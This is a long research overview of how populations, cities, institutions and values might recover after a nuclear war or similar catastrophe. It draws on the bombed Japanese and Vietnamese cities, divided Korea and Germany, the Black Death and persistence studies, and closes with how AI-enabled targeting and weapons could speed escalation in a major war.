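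*Population After a Catastrophe* argues that the population would probably never return to eight billion. Rapid growth in the past came from the *demographic transition*, in which death rates fell well before birth rates did. The post argues that family habits would probably persist after a catastrophe, so a woman who had planned on one or two children would not suddenly want five. If survivors rebuilt quickly, birth rates would return to today's levels in far less than 200 years. The population boom would be shorter and weaker than the one after 1800, and the population would peak lower.

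After the peak, the population would shrink. Every rich country except Israel has too few births to replace its population. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 29 percent smaller than the one before, and ten generations would reduce 800 million people to fewer than 30 million. The post raises the concern that there would then be too few people to maintain industry and too little time to find a remedy.

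A commenter objected that some subgroup with large families, such as the Amish, would eventually make up most of the population. A group of 380,000, the post's figure for the Amish, would indeed pass eight billion in about 360 years if it doubled every 25. The author replies that the tendency to have large families is not fully heritable and that groups become more like their neighbours as they grow. Early Mormon leaders had dozens of children, while Mormons in a 2011 survey had 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 among Americans generally. But the author concedes that a high-fertility group is far more likely to become the majority after a catastrophe.

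The author also expects birth rates to rise again if a shrinking population lost its industry, because every known pre-industrial society had high fertility. Low birth rates therefore look unlikely to keep humanity small forever. The argument that they would is strongest if industry returns quickly, so it is a strange reason to doubt that industry would return. The more serious concern is that a small industrial society might not last.

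### Published estimates of the chance and the time

Rodriguez gives the most explicit estimates. She expects that surviving tools and knowledge would make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the first industrialisation. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess, and 1,000 to 33,000 on her pessimistic one. She estimates the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 percent, based on how likely humanity is to survive that long at the natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year.

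This calculation assumes that industry returns if people survive long enough and that only natural hazards can wipe them out, so it is much narrower than its result suggests. The table shows how the chance of surviving until industry returns changes if wars, leftover pathogens and other dangers raise the yearly risk of extinction to 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Wait for recovery | Natural risk only | Risk of 1 in 10,000 a year |
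|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 99.9% | 90% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 69% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 4% |

The extra danger hardly matters if recovery takes a century or two, but if it takes tens of thousands of years, the outcome depends almost entirely on a risk that nobody has measured. Rodriguez warns that parts of her 2019–2020 draft are probably substantially wrong, and she now considers stagnation somewhat more likely.

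Ruhl is more sceptical of all such numbers. He says researchers are fundamentally speculating about the chance of recovery and about how grief and trauma would affect rebuilding. In a review printed with Ruhl's guide, Scouras writes that it is unclear "how many centuries civilization would be thrown back" by a war between the major nuclear powers. Nobody knows nearly enough to justify a figure such as 99.99 percent. The evidence better supports a high chance of recovery within decades or a few centuries if an industrial region survives, and a probable but much slower and less certain recovery if none does.

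## What do past wars and disasters show about which effects persist?

After past wars, bombed cities usually regained their populations within about twenty years, while some of the borders and institutions that the victors created are still in place after eighty years. Economists have tested the recovery of cities carefully by comparing bombed places with unbombed ones. The evidence that borders and institutions last comes from a few famous cases and from heavily criticized statistical studies of much older events.

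### The bombed cities of Japan

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, mostly in its last five months. They destroyed almost half the buildings and two thirds of the productive capacity in those cities, and killed about 300,000 people. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) examines whether the cities stayed smaller than they would otherwise have been.

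The study followed 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80 percent had almost no casualties, often for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. The Americans spared Kyoto because they thought destroying such a historic city might stiffen Japanese resistance, and Niigata because they were saving it as a possible nuclear target. Sapporo was largely out of range. The growth of the spared cities gives a rough idea of how the bombed ones would have grown in peace.

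The test compares each city's growth after the war with its population change during the war:

*growth after the war = (ρ − 1) × population change during the war + other influences*

Here *ρ* is the share of the wartime shock that remains at the end of the period. If the damage is permanent, *ρ* is 1, the first term disappears, and bombed cities grow no faster than others. If *ρ* is 0, the multiplier is −1 and a city regains everything it lost. Wartime population change also reflects older trends, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

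They estimated the multiplier at −1.05 by 1960, which means that the typical city had fully recovered its relative size within 15 years. When they allowed for growth before the war, the multiplier was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. By these more cautious estimates, a city that had lost 10 percent of its share of the national population had regained about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

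Most of this movement was refugees going home. In the cities with any casualties, deaths averaged only 1 percent of residents. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are better tests, because the bombs immediately killed about 21 percent and 8.5 percent of their residents, by a count that Davis and Weinstein consider too low. Lasting decline also seemed more likely there because other Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and because people could move to nearby cities of similar size. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly, though the survivors' extra cancer risk lasted for life. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein 2004), a follow-up covering 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, found that bombed cities typically regained even the same industries they had before.

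Davis and Weinstein think geography explains most of this, because a harbour or a river plain is as useful after a fire as before it. Their longer records fit that view: the ranking of Japan's regions by population density in the year 725 has a correlation of 0.71 with the ranking in 1998. But *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, which looks at individual blocks within Hiroshima, finds that the flattened centre was the main hub of the city's economy again within five years, and that the location's observable features do not explain why. People may have rebuilt there because they owned the plots, or because they expected everyone else to come back. Unlike a harbour, those expectations might not survive the loss of the government and the land registry.

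The study measures each city's size relative to other Japanese cities, so it would detect no damage from a war that halved every city's population. The finding on aid has the same limitation. Reconstruction grants explain less than one percentage point of the growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960, when these cities grew by 55 to 96 percent. However, most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies went to people regardless of where they lived, and a comparison between cities cannot measure how that support affected the country as a whole.

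### The bombed districts of Vietnam

Unlike Japan, which was already industrial when the bombing began, Vietnam in the 1960s was poor and mostly rural. Some economists would expect heavy bombing to leave such a country in a *poverty trap*, where people are too poor to save and so never replace what they lost. Between 1964 and 1973, American aircraft dropped about 7.7 million tons of munitions on Indochina, more than three times what the US Air Force had used in the Second World War. *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2011) compared 584 Vietnamese districts to see whether the worst-hit ones were still poorer about 25 years later.

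The Americans may have bombed places that were already poor, so simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts could mislead. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the line that divided North from South Vietnam. Foreign powers settled on that line in 1954 after hard bargaining, and they could as easily have chosen the 16th or the 18th. Fighting then concentrated around it. For each degree of latitude farther from the line, a district received about 17 fewer bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre, against an average of 32. If distance from the line affected later poverty only through the bombing, comparing districts at different distances isolates the bombing's effect.

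By this method, average bombing, compared with none, raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by an estimated 0.8 percentage points. The plausible range runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5, in a country where 41 percent of people were poor. There was also no clear harm to literacy or population density, and heavily bombed districts had better access to electricity.

The recovery may have taken most of three decades. In 1992 and 1993, heavily bombed provinces still seemed somewhat poorer, although the difference was not statistically significant. Over the next ten years, consumption per person grew about 10 percentage points more in a province with average bombing than in an unbombed one, and by 2002 the gap had closed. Nobody knows how large the gap was at first, because there are hardly any local data for the 1970s and early 1980s.

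Vietnam's government helped the bombed provinces recover. In 1985, the more heavily bombed half of the provinces got 50 percent more state investment per person than the other half, and foreign donors later contributed to reconstruction. Much of the bombing had also hit forest and farmland, where there was little to rebuild.

The result may not hold for the most extreme destruction. Miguel and Roland left out Quang Tri district, where the bombing was almost 100 times the average. Some of their estimates suggest that poverty may have lasted in the surrounding province, also called Quang Tri, where only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped the bombs. A corrigendum in the repository *impact bombing vietnam* corrects district locations and the list of districts that had belonged to South Vietnam, and updates the estimates, so the original figures are best treated as approximate.

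Like the Japanese study, this one cannot measure harm to the whole country. Income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland call this comparison suggestive but speculative, since the countries differed in many other ways. One difference was central planning, which the winning side extended to the South and kept until the late 1980s. If planning accounts for much of the gap, the war's political outcome did more lasting damage than the explosives.

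Laos seems to be an exception to the rule that bombed places recover. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of American bombing has hindered growth and the shift out of farming in the country, which remains one of the poorest in the world. Many unexploded bombs still lie in the soil, making land dangerous to plough or build on, so part of the damage continues, whereas in Japan it stopped when the fires went out. A nuclear war fought with ground-level explosions might also do continuing damage, because fallout would keep land out of use for decades.

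### Divided Germany and Korea

Seoul and Pyongyang recovered from the Korean War, but Korea is still divided. American bombers flattened much of Pyongyang between 1950 and 1953, and Seoul changed hands four times. The inhabitants rebuilt both cities, which are now far larger than before the war. The border is still close to the 38th parallel, where American officers drew it on a map in August 1945 as a temporary line between two occupying armies.

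The two halves of Korea had shared a language and a state for about a thousand years, and the North began with most of the heavy industry and electric power. Outside estimates now put income per person in the South at more than twenty times that in the North, though North Korea publishes little data. The two political systems, along with sanctions and the support each side received from its allies, are more likely causes than the North's geography, which can hardly explain such a large gap.

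Germany reunified in 1990 after 45 years of division, so it shows what happens after a border disappears. Output per person in the East was then less than half the western level and has since risen to about three quarters, with the help of well over a trillion euros from the West. Surveys found that East Germans expected more from the state than West Germans did, but that the difference was narrowing as younger generations replaced older ones.

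Some of the remaining gap between East and West Germany may come from older differences or from migration rather than from four decades of communist rule. The regions that became East Germany already had more working-class residents and fewer churchgoers before the Second World War. About three million people then moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they probably differed from those who stayed.

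### The institutions of 1945

The victors of the Second World War also designed institutions for the rest of the world. At Bretton Woods in New Hampshire in 1944, they agreed to set up a system of fixed exchange rates, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. A year later they founded the United Nations and gave five countries permanent seats on its Security Council, each with a veto.

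Some of these arrangements have lasted much longer than others:

| Arrangement | Began | Ended | What kept it going or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | 1920 | 1946 | Major powers left or never joined, and the United Nations replaced it |
| Fixed exchange rates | 1944 | 1973 | The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 |
| IMF and World Bank | 1944 | – | Major changes need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16 percent |
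| Security Council veto | 1945 | – | Each permanent member can block any change to the UN Charter |
| Two Korean states | 1948 | – | Neither side can conquer the other at an acceptable cost |
| Two German states | 1949 | 1990 | Moscow stopped using force to keep the eastern one in power |
| Two Vietnamese states | 1954 | 1976 | The North won the war |

The veto is the clearest case of a war's outcome becoming fixed in law. Amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members, and none has a reason to give up its veto. The permanent seats have remained even when the governments holding them changed. China's passed from the government in Taiwan to the one in Beijing in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991. India, the most populous country, still has no permanent seat because permanent membership reflects who won the war in 1945.

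A city recovers because something that survives the damage, such as a harbour or a title deed, draws people back to the old arrangement. Institutions often have nothing like this, and once a new arrangement exists, people plan around it and those who benefit defend it. The effect of a shock on an institution may therefore last, with little fading, until another shock comes (in the terms of the Japanese study, *ρ* stays close to 1).

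Such shocks ended four of the seven arrangements in the table within 45 years, and two of those four were borders. These cases are also weaker evidence than the study of 303 Japanese cities, because they are famous and people remember the institutions that lasted. We also can't observe what would have happened without the war. Governments would probably still have created some international lender by now, but it's hard to imagine them giving a veto to the same five countries.

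### The Black Death in western and eastern Europe

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed between a third and half of the population within about five years. That makes it a better guide than either world war to how very heavy loss of life affects a society. It left fields, ploughs and buildings intact, so there was more of each per survivor. If 40 percent of people died, for example, the survivors would have two thirds more land per person.

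The Black Death made workers scarce, and in western Europe their pay rose. The English government passed laws in 1349 and 1351 to hold wages at their old level, but employers competed for workers and the limits gradually failed. By the middle of the fifteenth century, an English labourer's wage could buy roughly twice as much as before. Most serfs, who had owed their lords labour and could not freely leave, became tenants or wage workers, and English serfdom had nearly vanished by 1500.

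In much of eastern Europe, institutions moved in the opposite direction. From the late fifteenth century, lords in Poland, Prussia and Bohemia tied peasants more tightly to the land and demanded more unpaid work. Prussia began to abolish serfdom only in 1807, and Russia, where serfdom had also spread, began in 1861.

The same scarcity of labour could produce both results. A worker who is hard to replace can bargain for better pay, but a lord also gains more by preventing that worker from leaving. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcome depended on who was stronger, and that western villages had the organisation to resist their lords while eastern ones did not. Other historians give more weight to the grain trade, which made forced labour on eastern estates profitable, or to towns where a runaway could find work. The plague may also have been milder in parts of the east.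 Eastern serfdom tightened more than a century after the first outbreak, so the plague can only be part of the explanation.

The effect on wages eventually faded. England's population did not return to its pre-plague level until the seventeenth century, and as it grew, labourers lost much of their wage gains. The differences in labour institutions lasted longer, until governments abolished serfdom. The population took far longer to recover than Japan's, partly because the plague kept coming back.

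### Can anyone detect effects that last for centuries?

Many economists claim to have found much longer effects. One well-known study reports that German towns whose residents attacked Jews during the Black Death were more violently antisemitic under the Nazis. Another links serfdom in the Russian Empire to lower living standards today. If results like these are right, a catastrophe could shape attitudes and incomes for hundreds of years.

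The economist Morgan Kelly thinks much of this evidence may be a statistical illusion. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly 2019) examined 27 such studies, and a later version (Conley and Kelly 2024) examined 30. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another in income, religion, soil and much else, so a study that treats each place as an independent observation overstates the strength of its evidence.

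Conley and Kelly demonstrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns and two maps of random noise, one labelled as history and the other as a modern outcome. The maps are unrelated, but on each one, nearby towns have similar values. A standard test should find a significant link between the maps about 5 percent of the time, but in repeated simulations it found one 38 percent of the time. The similarity between neighbours makes the variance of an average across the towns about 20 times larger, so the 250 towns contain about as much information as 12 independent ones.

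Broad geographic trends cause a second problem. In Italy, incomes and many other things fall from north to south, so any two of them will appear related. When Kelly applied three checks for such trends to 25 studies in *Understanding Persistence*, the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. In the newer set of 30, simple controls for trends made ten results statistically insignificant. When Conley and Kelly also corrected for the similarity of neighbouring places, only two of the 30 remained significant at the usual 5 percent level.

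The other 28 effects may still exist. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result may only reflect poor data, and that they tested one main calculation from each paper, not all its evidence. The pogrom result barely changed when they added simple trend controls, while the serfdom result weakened. They conclude that the legacies of history could be very large or trivial, and that we cannot tell which from the available data.

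In *Persistence*, Voth replies that the critiques are themselves questionable and that persistence is real, although he accepts that some researchers have misattributed causes or searched selectively for significant results. He wants researchers to study how effects persist and when they stop. Voth co-wrote the pogrom study, so he has a stake in the dispute, but his suggestion is good because a correlation across 600 years is much more convincing if researchers can show what carried the effect from one generation to the next.

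Kelly's criticism matters less for the post-war institutions, because showing that the veto still exists doesn't require a regression. It also does little to weaken the Japanese result. In the simulation of imaginary towns, an estimate has to be 4.4 times its standard error to be convincing, and the main Japanese estimate is nearly 11 times its standard error. The criticism matters more for the Vietnamese study, because its main finding is the absence of a clear effect. If the true uncertainty is larger than Miguel and Roland calculated, moderate lasting harm to the bombed districts becomes harder to rule out. They checked their results with an earlier correction that Conley had devised, but Conley and Kelly show that such corrections can still understate the uncertainty.

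### How much of this applies to a global nuclear war?

The evidence on rebuilding applies fairly directly to a war that destroyed a few dozen cities and produced little soot. Hiroshima had a functioning centre again within five years of a nuclear attack, and there is no obvious reason why a modern city in a working country could not do the same. Larger weapons and fallout would slow rebuilding.

Recovery from a full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would probably be slower than recovery in Japan and Western Europe after the Second World War. Most Japanese cities were nearly untouched and could supply the rest. Japan also received American food and raw materials, and its factories later sold goods to the American army during the Korean War. Western Europe received about $13 billion in American aid under the Marshall Plan. A nuclear war might leave no country able to send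 help on that scale. None of the historical cases destroyed industry everywhere at once, so the recovery of bombed cities is almost no evidence of whether survivors could rebuild without an industrial region to supply them.

Deaths would also be on a different scale. On average, about one in a hundred residents of the bombed Japanese cities died, while in the worst famine simulation four in five people have no food after two years.

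The Black Death comes closer to that scale, and Europe's farms, towns and most of its knowledge survived it. But the plague did not damage the harvest. Suppose a nuclear war kills 40 percent of people and the cold halves food production for several years. Each survivor would have about 17 percent less food than before, despite having two thirds more land. Wages might still rise once the climate recovered, if the survivors had the seed, tools and animals to farm the empty land.

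Past wars may be a better guide to the political effects of a nuclear war than to the physical ones, because political effects don't depend on outside aid. In Korea and Germany, the location of the armies when the fighting stopped mattered more for the next half-century than the amount of bombing. The lasting effects of a nuclear war could likewise depend on who controlled the surviving ports, farmland and weapons in the first few years. However, the settlement of 1945 also relied on a victor whose own industry was intact. If a nuclear war left every major power in ruins, borders and rulers might change many times before they became stable.

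## Would the societies after a nuclear war have worse values and institutions?

For a decade or more after a large nuclear war, hunger and emergency government would probably make most societies less free and less generous. The longer-term effects are much harder to predict, and the few people who have written about them disagree even about whether values and institutions would end up better or worse. Rebuilding industry would not ensure that values and institutions recovered too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a recovery need not recreate present institutions, and that a society could recover from collapse and still permanently lose control over its own future.

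Any answer needs a standard for better and worse, and most writers use a broadly liberal one. Aldred (2022), in *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, counts democracy, individualism, equality and secularism as good and totalitarianism as bad. Nick Beckstead, who worked for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, gives a similar list in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015): democracy, tolerance, the end of slavery, equality for women and less violence. Religious readers may object to secularism, but hardly anyone would welcome the return of slavery, so the question makes sense even to people who reject part of these lists.

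Beckstead thinks catastrophes with survivors threaten the long-run future about as much as extinction does, because they are so much more likely. *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Brian Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) cites a 2008 survey of researchers, whose median estimates were a 10 percent chance that nuclear wars would kill over a billion people and a 1 percent chance that they would cause human extinction. These figures make a nuclear war that kills over a billion people but leaves survivors nine times as likely as one that causes extinction, so such wars would do as much expected harm if, on average, they reduced what humanity could otherwise achieve by a ninth. Bad values would have to be severe and very persistent to do that much damage by themselves, though Beckstead also counts the chance that civilisation never recovers.

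### Re-rolling the dice

Aldred asks readers to imagine 100 worlds like this one in which 90 percent of people die and technology later recovers completely, and to estimate how many would end up with worse, similar, or better values than before. A commenter describes such a collapse as *re-rolling the dice*. On this view, present values came partly from luck, and a new set would develop after a collapse.

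If present values are unusually good by luck, the values of societies after a nuclear war will probably be worse. The commenter reports an argument that present values are in the top tenth of what history could have produced, since most past societies had worse values and a different empire, such as the Soviet or the Nazi one, might have dominated the modern world. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill similarly thinks the world is more democratic than one should expect from "a reroll of history". If present values are only average, the values that emerge after a war are about as likely to be better as worse.

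The starting point matters as much as the luck. Survivors would not begin in 1000 BC, with no idea of elections or human rights. A simple formula shows how much this changes:

*expected values after recovery = s × present values + (1 − s) × historical average*

Here *s* is the share of present values that survivors pass on. Suppose present values score 80 out of 100 and history produces values that score 50 on average (both numbers are invented). If survivors pass on nine tenths of their values, the expected score is 77. If they pass on none, it is 50. If present values also score 50, the expected score is 50 whatever *s* is, although a small *s* still makes the outcome less predictable.

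The formula leaves out moral progress. If societies tend to improve their values over time, survivors who already reject slavery would start with far better values than people had in 1000 BC, and their descendants might end up with better values than people have today.

It is hard to tell how lucky the present is. David Manheim, another commenter on Aldred's question, sees no reason to assume luck. He argues that moral reasoning developed once and could develop again, and he thinks a world under different empires could have adopted a more egalitarian view of economics. In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, a study on the same forum, OscarD (2026) notes that people everywhere tend to admire the values they grew up with, as the Romans probably did. OscarD also suggests, without much confidence, that people who ask how common democracy is mostly live in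 worlds that have it. If so, our asking is a slight reason to think this world is more democratic than most.

Aldred guessed that values would be worse in 50 of the 100 worlds, similar in 20 and better in 30. One reader put the chance of worse values at 69 percent, and another put the chance of better ones at 55 percent. A third reader rated the three outcomes equally likely and said they had almost no idea, which is probably the most accurate answer.

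### A war that leaves industrial states standing

Industrial countries that kept their schools, courts and libraries would keep most of their values rather than developing new ones by chance. The war could still make the world worse by changing which countries were powerful and how they governed.

MacAskill worries that a catastrophe would destroy existing democracies, and the United States and its European allies would be obvious targets. OscarD replies that Russia and China would suffer about as badly. The places likely to suffer least are Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic. OscarD got this list partly by asking language models, though published research also supports including Australia and New Zealand.

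Which of them is right depends partly on how much soot the fires produce. After the most severe nuclear winter, most of the working farmland and industry would be in the Southern Hemisphere. But if the fires produced little soot and China stayed out of a war between the United States and Russia, a one-party state would have the largest intact economy. MacAskill's worry would then seem much more justified, even though India, Brazil and Indonesia would also be intact. A democracy that escapes the bombs can also become undemocratic later, as Aird fears might happen in New Zealand.

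Hunger would give every government reasons to take more power. A state that rations food for years has to seize grain, guard warehouses and punish hoarders, and it may well postpone elections. Such powers can be temporary. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, then voted within two months of Germany's surrender. But Britain had won its war and could import food. A severe nuclear winter would last longer than the Second World War, and the emergency would have no clear endpoint such as a surrender.

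The famine could also reward selfish policies. If trade collapsed, a country that banned food exports and turned refugees away might lose fewer people than one that shared, and its citizens could reasonably conclude that closed borders had saved them. MacAskill expects the culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded, but he gives no data for this. Tomasik adds, plausibly, that poor and frightened people have less energy to care about the suffering of others.

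Beckstead argues more generally that we could not be confident of scientific and moral progress continuing after a very large shock, because both have improved unusually fast over the past few centuries and historians do not agree about why. He compares civilisation to a sapling that loses 40 percent of its branches, whose owner has no idea how trees grow and so cannot be confident that it will still become a great redwood. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed about 5 percent of humanity or less, so they are a poor guide to a much larger shock. The Black Death was large enough, but it came before the period of fast progress.

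This argument supports uncertainty more than pessimism, because someone who does not understand trees cannot rule out that pruning helps them. Wars have sometimes coincided with moral progress. Germany gave women the vote in 1918 and France did in 1944, although historians dispute how much the wars contributed. Beckstead responds to such objections that humanity's present course looks fairly good, so a major change could increase the risks more than it could reduce them.

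A disaster might also frighten governments into working together, as the Second World War did when it led to the United Nations. Beckstead doubts that people learn such general lessons. People often cite the 1918 flu when arguing for pandemic preparation, but it did little to make anyone careful about nuclear weapons. A commenter objects that a war, unlike the flu, would be a failure of coordination, so survivors might learn to coordinate better on everything. Beckstead replies that earlier wars also came from coordination failures and don't seem to have helped much with climate change. Tomasik thinks wars usually lead to more wars, and that without the First World War there would have been no Second. But the First World War also led to the League of Nations, so a war can prompt new institutions and also create the grievances that destroy them.

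Some people think that if a war set technology back more than morals and institutions, humanity would be wiser by the time it built its most dangerous inventions. Beckstead sees no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than social progress, since it could damage the sources of both.

### A collapse with no industrial state left

If no industrial state survived, much more would depend on what people remembered. Manheim suspects that most modern values would survive if fewer than 99 percent of people died, though he thinks some norms might break down permanently. OscarD expects that people in places such as Australia would remember democracy fairly well and want it back if rebuilding took tens or hundreds of years, but perhaps not if it took thousands. The pessimists in the discussion of Aldred's question think survivors would probably lose education and literacy. In that case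 the books would be of little use, and values and institutions would develop almost from scratch.

OscarD used the language model Claude to study how often democracy arises on its own. Claude listed 74 major civilisations and scored each on how democratic it was and how closely it was connected to an earlier democratic society. OscarD then quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. Democracy seemed to have about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois of North America, and Tlaxcala, a Mexican state that resisted the Aztecs. All the other democracies descended culturally from these, especially Greece.

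OscarD concludes that if more than a few dozen independent societies existed after a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic features. If each of *n* societies has the same chance *q* of doing so, and they develop independently, then:

*chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Four out of 74 is about 5.4 percent, which gives 24 societies a 74 percent chance of producing at least one democracy. But with only four cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.5 to 13 percent, which would put the chance anywhere from 30 to 96 percent. OscarD doesn't make this calculation and doubts that the data could support much statistical analysis.

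The sample also has deeper problems. A list of major civilisations leaves out thousands of small societies, many of which made decisions in councils. Civilisations that inherited democratic ideas from Greece could never have counted as independent origins, so dividing by all 74 makes the rate look too low. Many of the 74 influenced one another, so they are not independent cases, just as the neighbouring towns in Conley and Kelly's simulation are not. Athenian democracy also excluded women and slaves. OscarD calls the result weak evidence and adds that industrialisation might plausibly have produced democracy without an ancient example.

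A single democracy among dozens of societies would matter little unless it came to lead the others. OscarD thinks it might, citing the argument in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that institutions open to many people support long-run growth. Tomasik quotes a summary of the same book, which adds that societies in which a small group exploits everyone else can also grow, as long as they are far behind the technological frontier. People rebuilding from textbooks and ruins would be in that position, copying technology rather than inventing it, so democracy's economic advantage would be smallest when it mattered most. Tomasik also thinks that military rivalry would push survivors towards better technology whatever their politics, and he cites China as an advanced country that is not a democracy.

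Cooperative groups may also be more likely to survive. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, but OscarD leans towards thinking that groups whose members help one another would do better over several years. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a literature review on societal collapse, gives this some support. Historically, societies in which more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. Strict obedience to rules does not seem to have helped in the same way, which is a mild argument against emergency rule. Still, people who cooperate closely within a group can treat outsiders with great cruelty. Tomasik warns that a rebuilding civilisation might control infighting through authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to the group.

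After a deep collapse, bad values would have time to fade before anyone had powerful technology again. If industrial states survived, there might be much less time. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, writes in a comment on OscarD's study that temporarily worse values could shape very capable AI and become locked in. He also thinks the world might be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism. If he is right, a war that left laboratories and data centres running could do more lasting damage to values than one that destroyed them, although it would kill far fewer people.

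### Could rival states still compromise?

Tomasik cares less about which values win than about whether groups with different values can reach bargains that give each some of what it wants. A commenter on Aldred's question similarly thinks that differences in coordination after a collapse would matter more than differences in values.

Tomasik gives several reasons why a catastrophe could make bargains harder to reach. It might destroy the institutions through which states negotiate, and some agreements are impossible without them, however clever the negotiators are. It might also make people value compromise less for its own sake. Finally, it could change what states expect of one another. Suppose two countries would each disarm if the other did, and would each arm if the other did. Both outcomes are stable, so each government does what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call the outcome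 both sides expect a *Schelling point*. After a nuclear war, most governments would probably expect their rivals to arm.

His historical evidence is the development of nuclear weapons. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War, and Pakistan began its programme after losing a war with India in 1971. He concludes that war tends to speed up military technology, make governments accept more risk and leave them too hostile to cooperate. He worries most about a race to build powerful AI.

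Shared danger can also bring enemies together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp became friendlier after they had to work together on problems that affected both groups. Tomasik considers it extremely speculative that catastrophes could have this effect. A famine also differs from the problems at the camp, because when there is too little food for everyone, each side can gain by taking the other's share.

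Tomasik gives priority to preventing suffering, and in 2015 he withdrew his tentative support for reducing catastrophic risks other than AI. Some of those catastrophes could cause extinction, which on a strict version of his view might prevent more suffering than it caused. His argument for compromise does not depend on this priority, since almost anyone with goals for the future has something to lose from an arms race.

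### Would food and power supplies protect values?

Denkenberger argues that preparing for a catastrophe would protect values as well as lives. If a war produced little soot, the main danger would be industrial losses spreading through global supply chains. People could then generate electricity with vehicles that run on wood gas, a fuel made by heating wood with little air. He expects that countries in a nuclear winter would by default ban trade and fight over food, but thinks they would be more likely to cooperate if they realised that cooperation could feed everyone. He expects less killing over scarce resources to lead to better values, a lower risk of global totalitarianism and less chance that bad values would end up in AI.

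The evidence gets weaker with each step. Crop models suggest that careful sharing could feed everyone in all but the largest simulated war. It is less clear that knowing this would make governments share, since export bans spread easily in the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008. The last step, that less conflict would lead to better values generations later, is Denkenberger's opinion, and he offers no data for it.

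Tomasik is generally sceptical of recovery measures such as shelters, because they would not prevent the chaos after a disaster and might make people less careful to avoid one. But he allows rare exceptions for measures that would also do a lot to keep society stable. Emergency food and power could qualify if they stopped hungry countries from attacking their neighbours. They would also save many lives, even if they had no effect on anyone's values.

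## How could AI-enabled weapons change the scale and course of a major war?

AI would probably do the most harm in a major war by making the war more likely to turn nuclear. Drones, targeting software and cyber attacks could make a conventional war longer and deadlier, but they could not easily kill as many people as nuclear weapons. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke also think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, even by their low threshold of a million deaths. They see much more danger in the use of AI around nuclear weapons.

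| Use of AI | State in 2026 | Main effect on a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets and advising commanders | Several armies do it in combat | Faster escalation, less time to catch mistakes |
| Nuclear warning and command | Supporting roles only, as far as anyone outside knows | Could raise or lower the risk of a mistaken launch |
| Tracking submarines and mobile missiles | Improving, with no public sign of full success | More pressure to fire first |
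| Autonomous drones | Millions of drones a year, mostly with human pilots | More deaths, longer wars |
| Cyber attack | AI already helps intruders | Harm to civilians, confusion about who attacked |
| Designing new weapons | Early research | Possibly the deadliest, and the least certain |

### Faster targeting and unintended escalation

Commanders already use advice from AI in war. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, describes *decision support systems*, which analyse intelligence data and recommend actions. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, such tools reportedly increased the number of targets Israeli analysts identified from about 50 a year to as many as 100 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Iran war, said AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always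 make the final decision to shoot.

The assurance that human approval provides depends on how much time the human has. An officer who must approve 100 targets in a ten-hour shift has six minutes for each, which may be enough to read the recommendation but not to check the evidence behind it.

Acting quickly becomes more dangerous when both sides can do it. For example, one side's software might classify the other's scattering of aircraft as preparation for an attack and recommend hitting the airfield. The other side's software might then classify that strike as the start of a larger campaign and recommend moving missiles out of their bases, which looks like preparation for a launch. If officers approve each step within minutes, the two countries could be several steps closer to a nuclear exchange before either government has discussed the first one.

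Nobody has observed a spiral like this in a war. The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same afternoon, and exchanges can now pause trading automatically. Armies have no equivalent pause, and deaths from even a few minutes of fighting can't be reversed.

RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study written for the British foreign ministry about non-nuclear command systems, concludes that current trends are, on balance, potentially destabilising. But it finds that old equipment, scattered data and slow purchasing hold armies back. For now, these obstacles probably protect against wars fought at machine speed.

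### Would greater precision save civilians?

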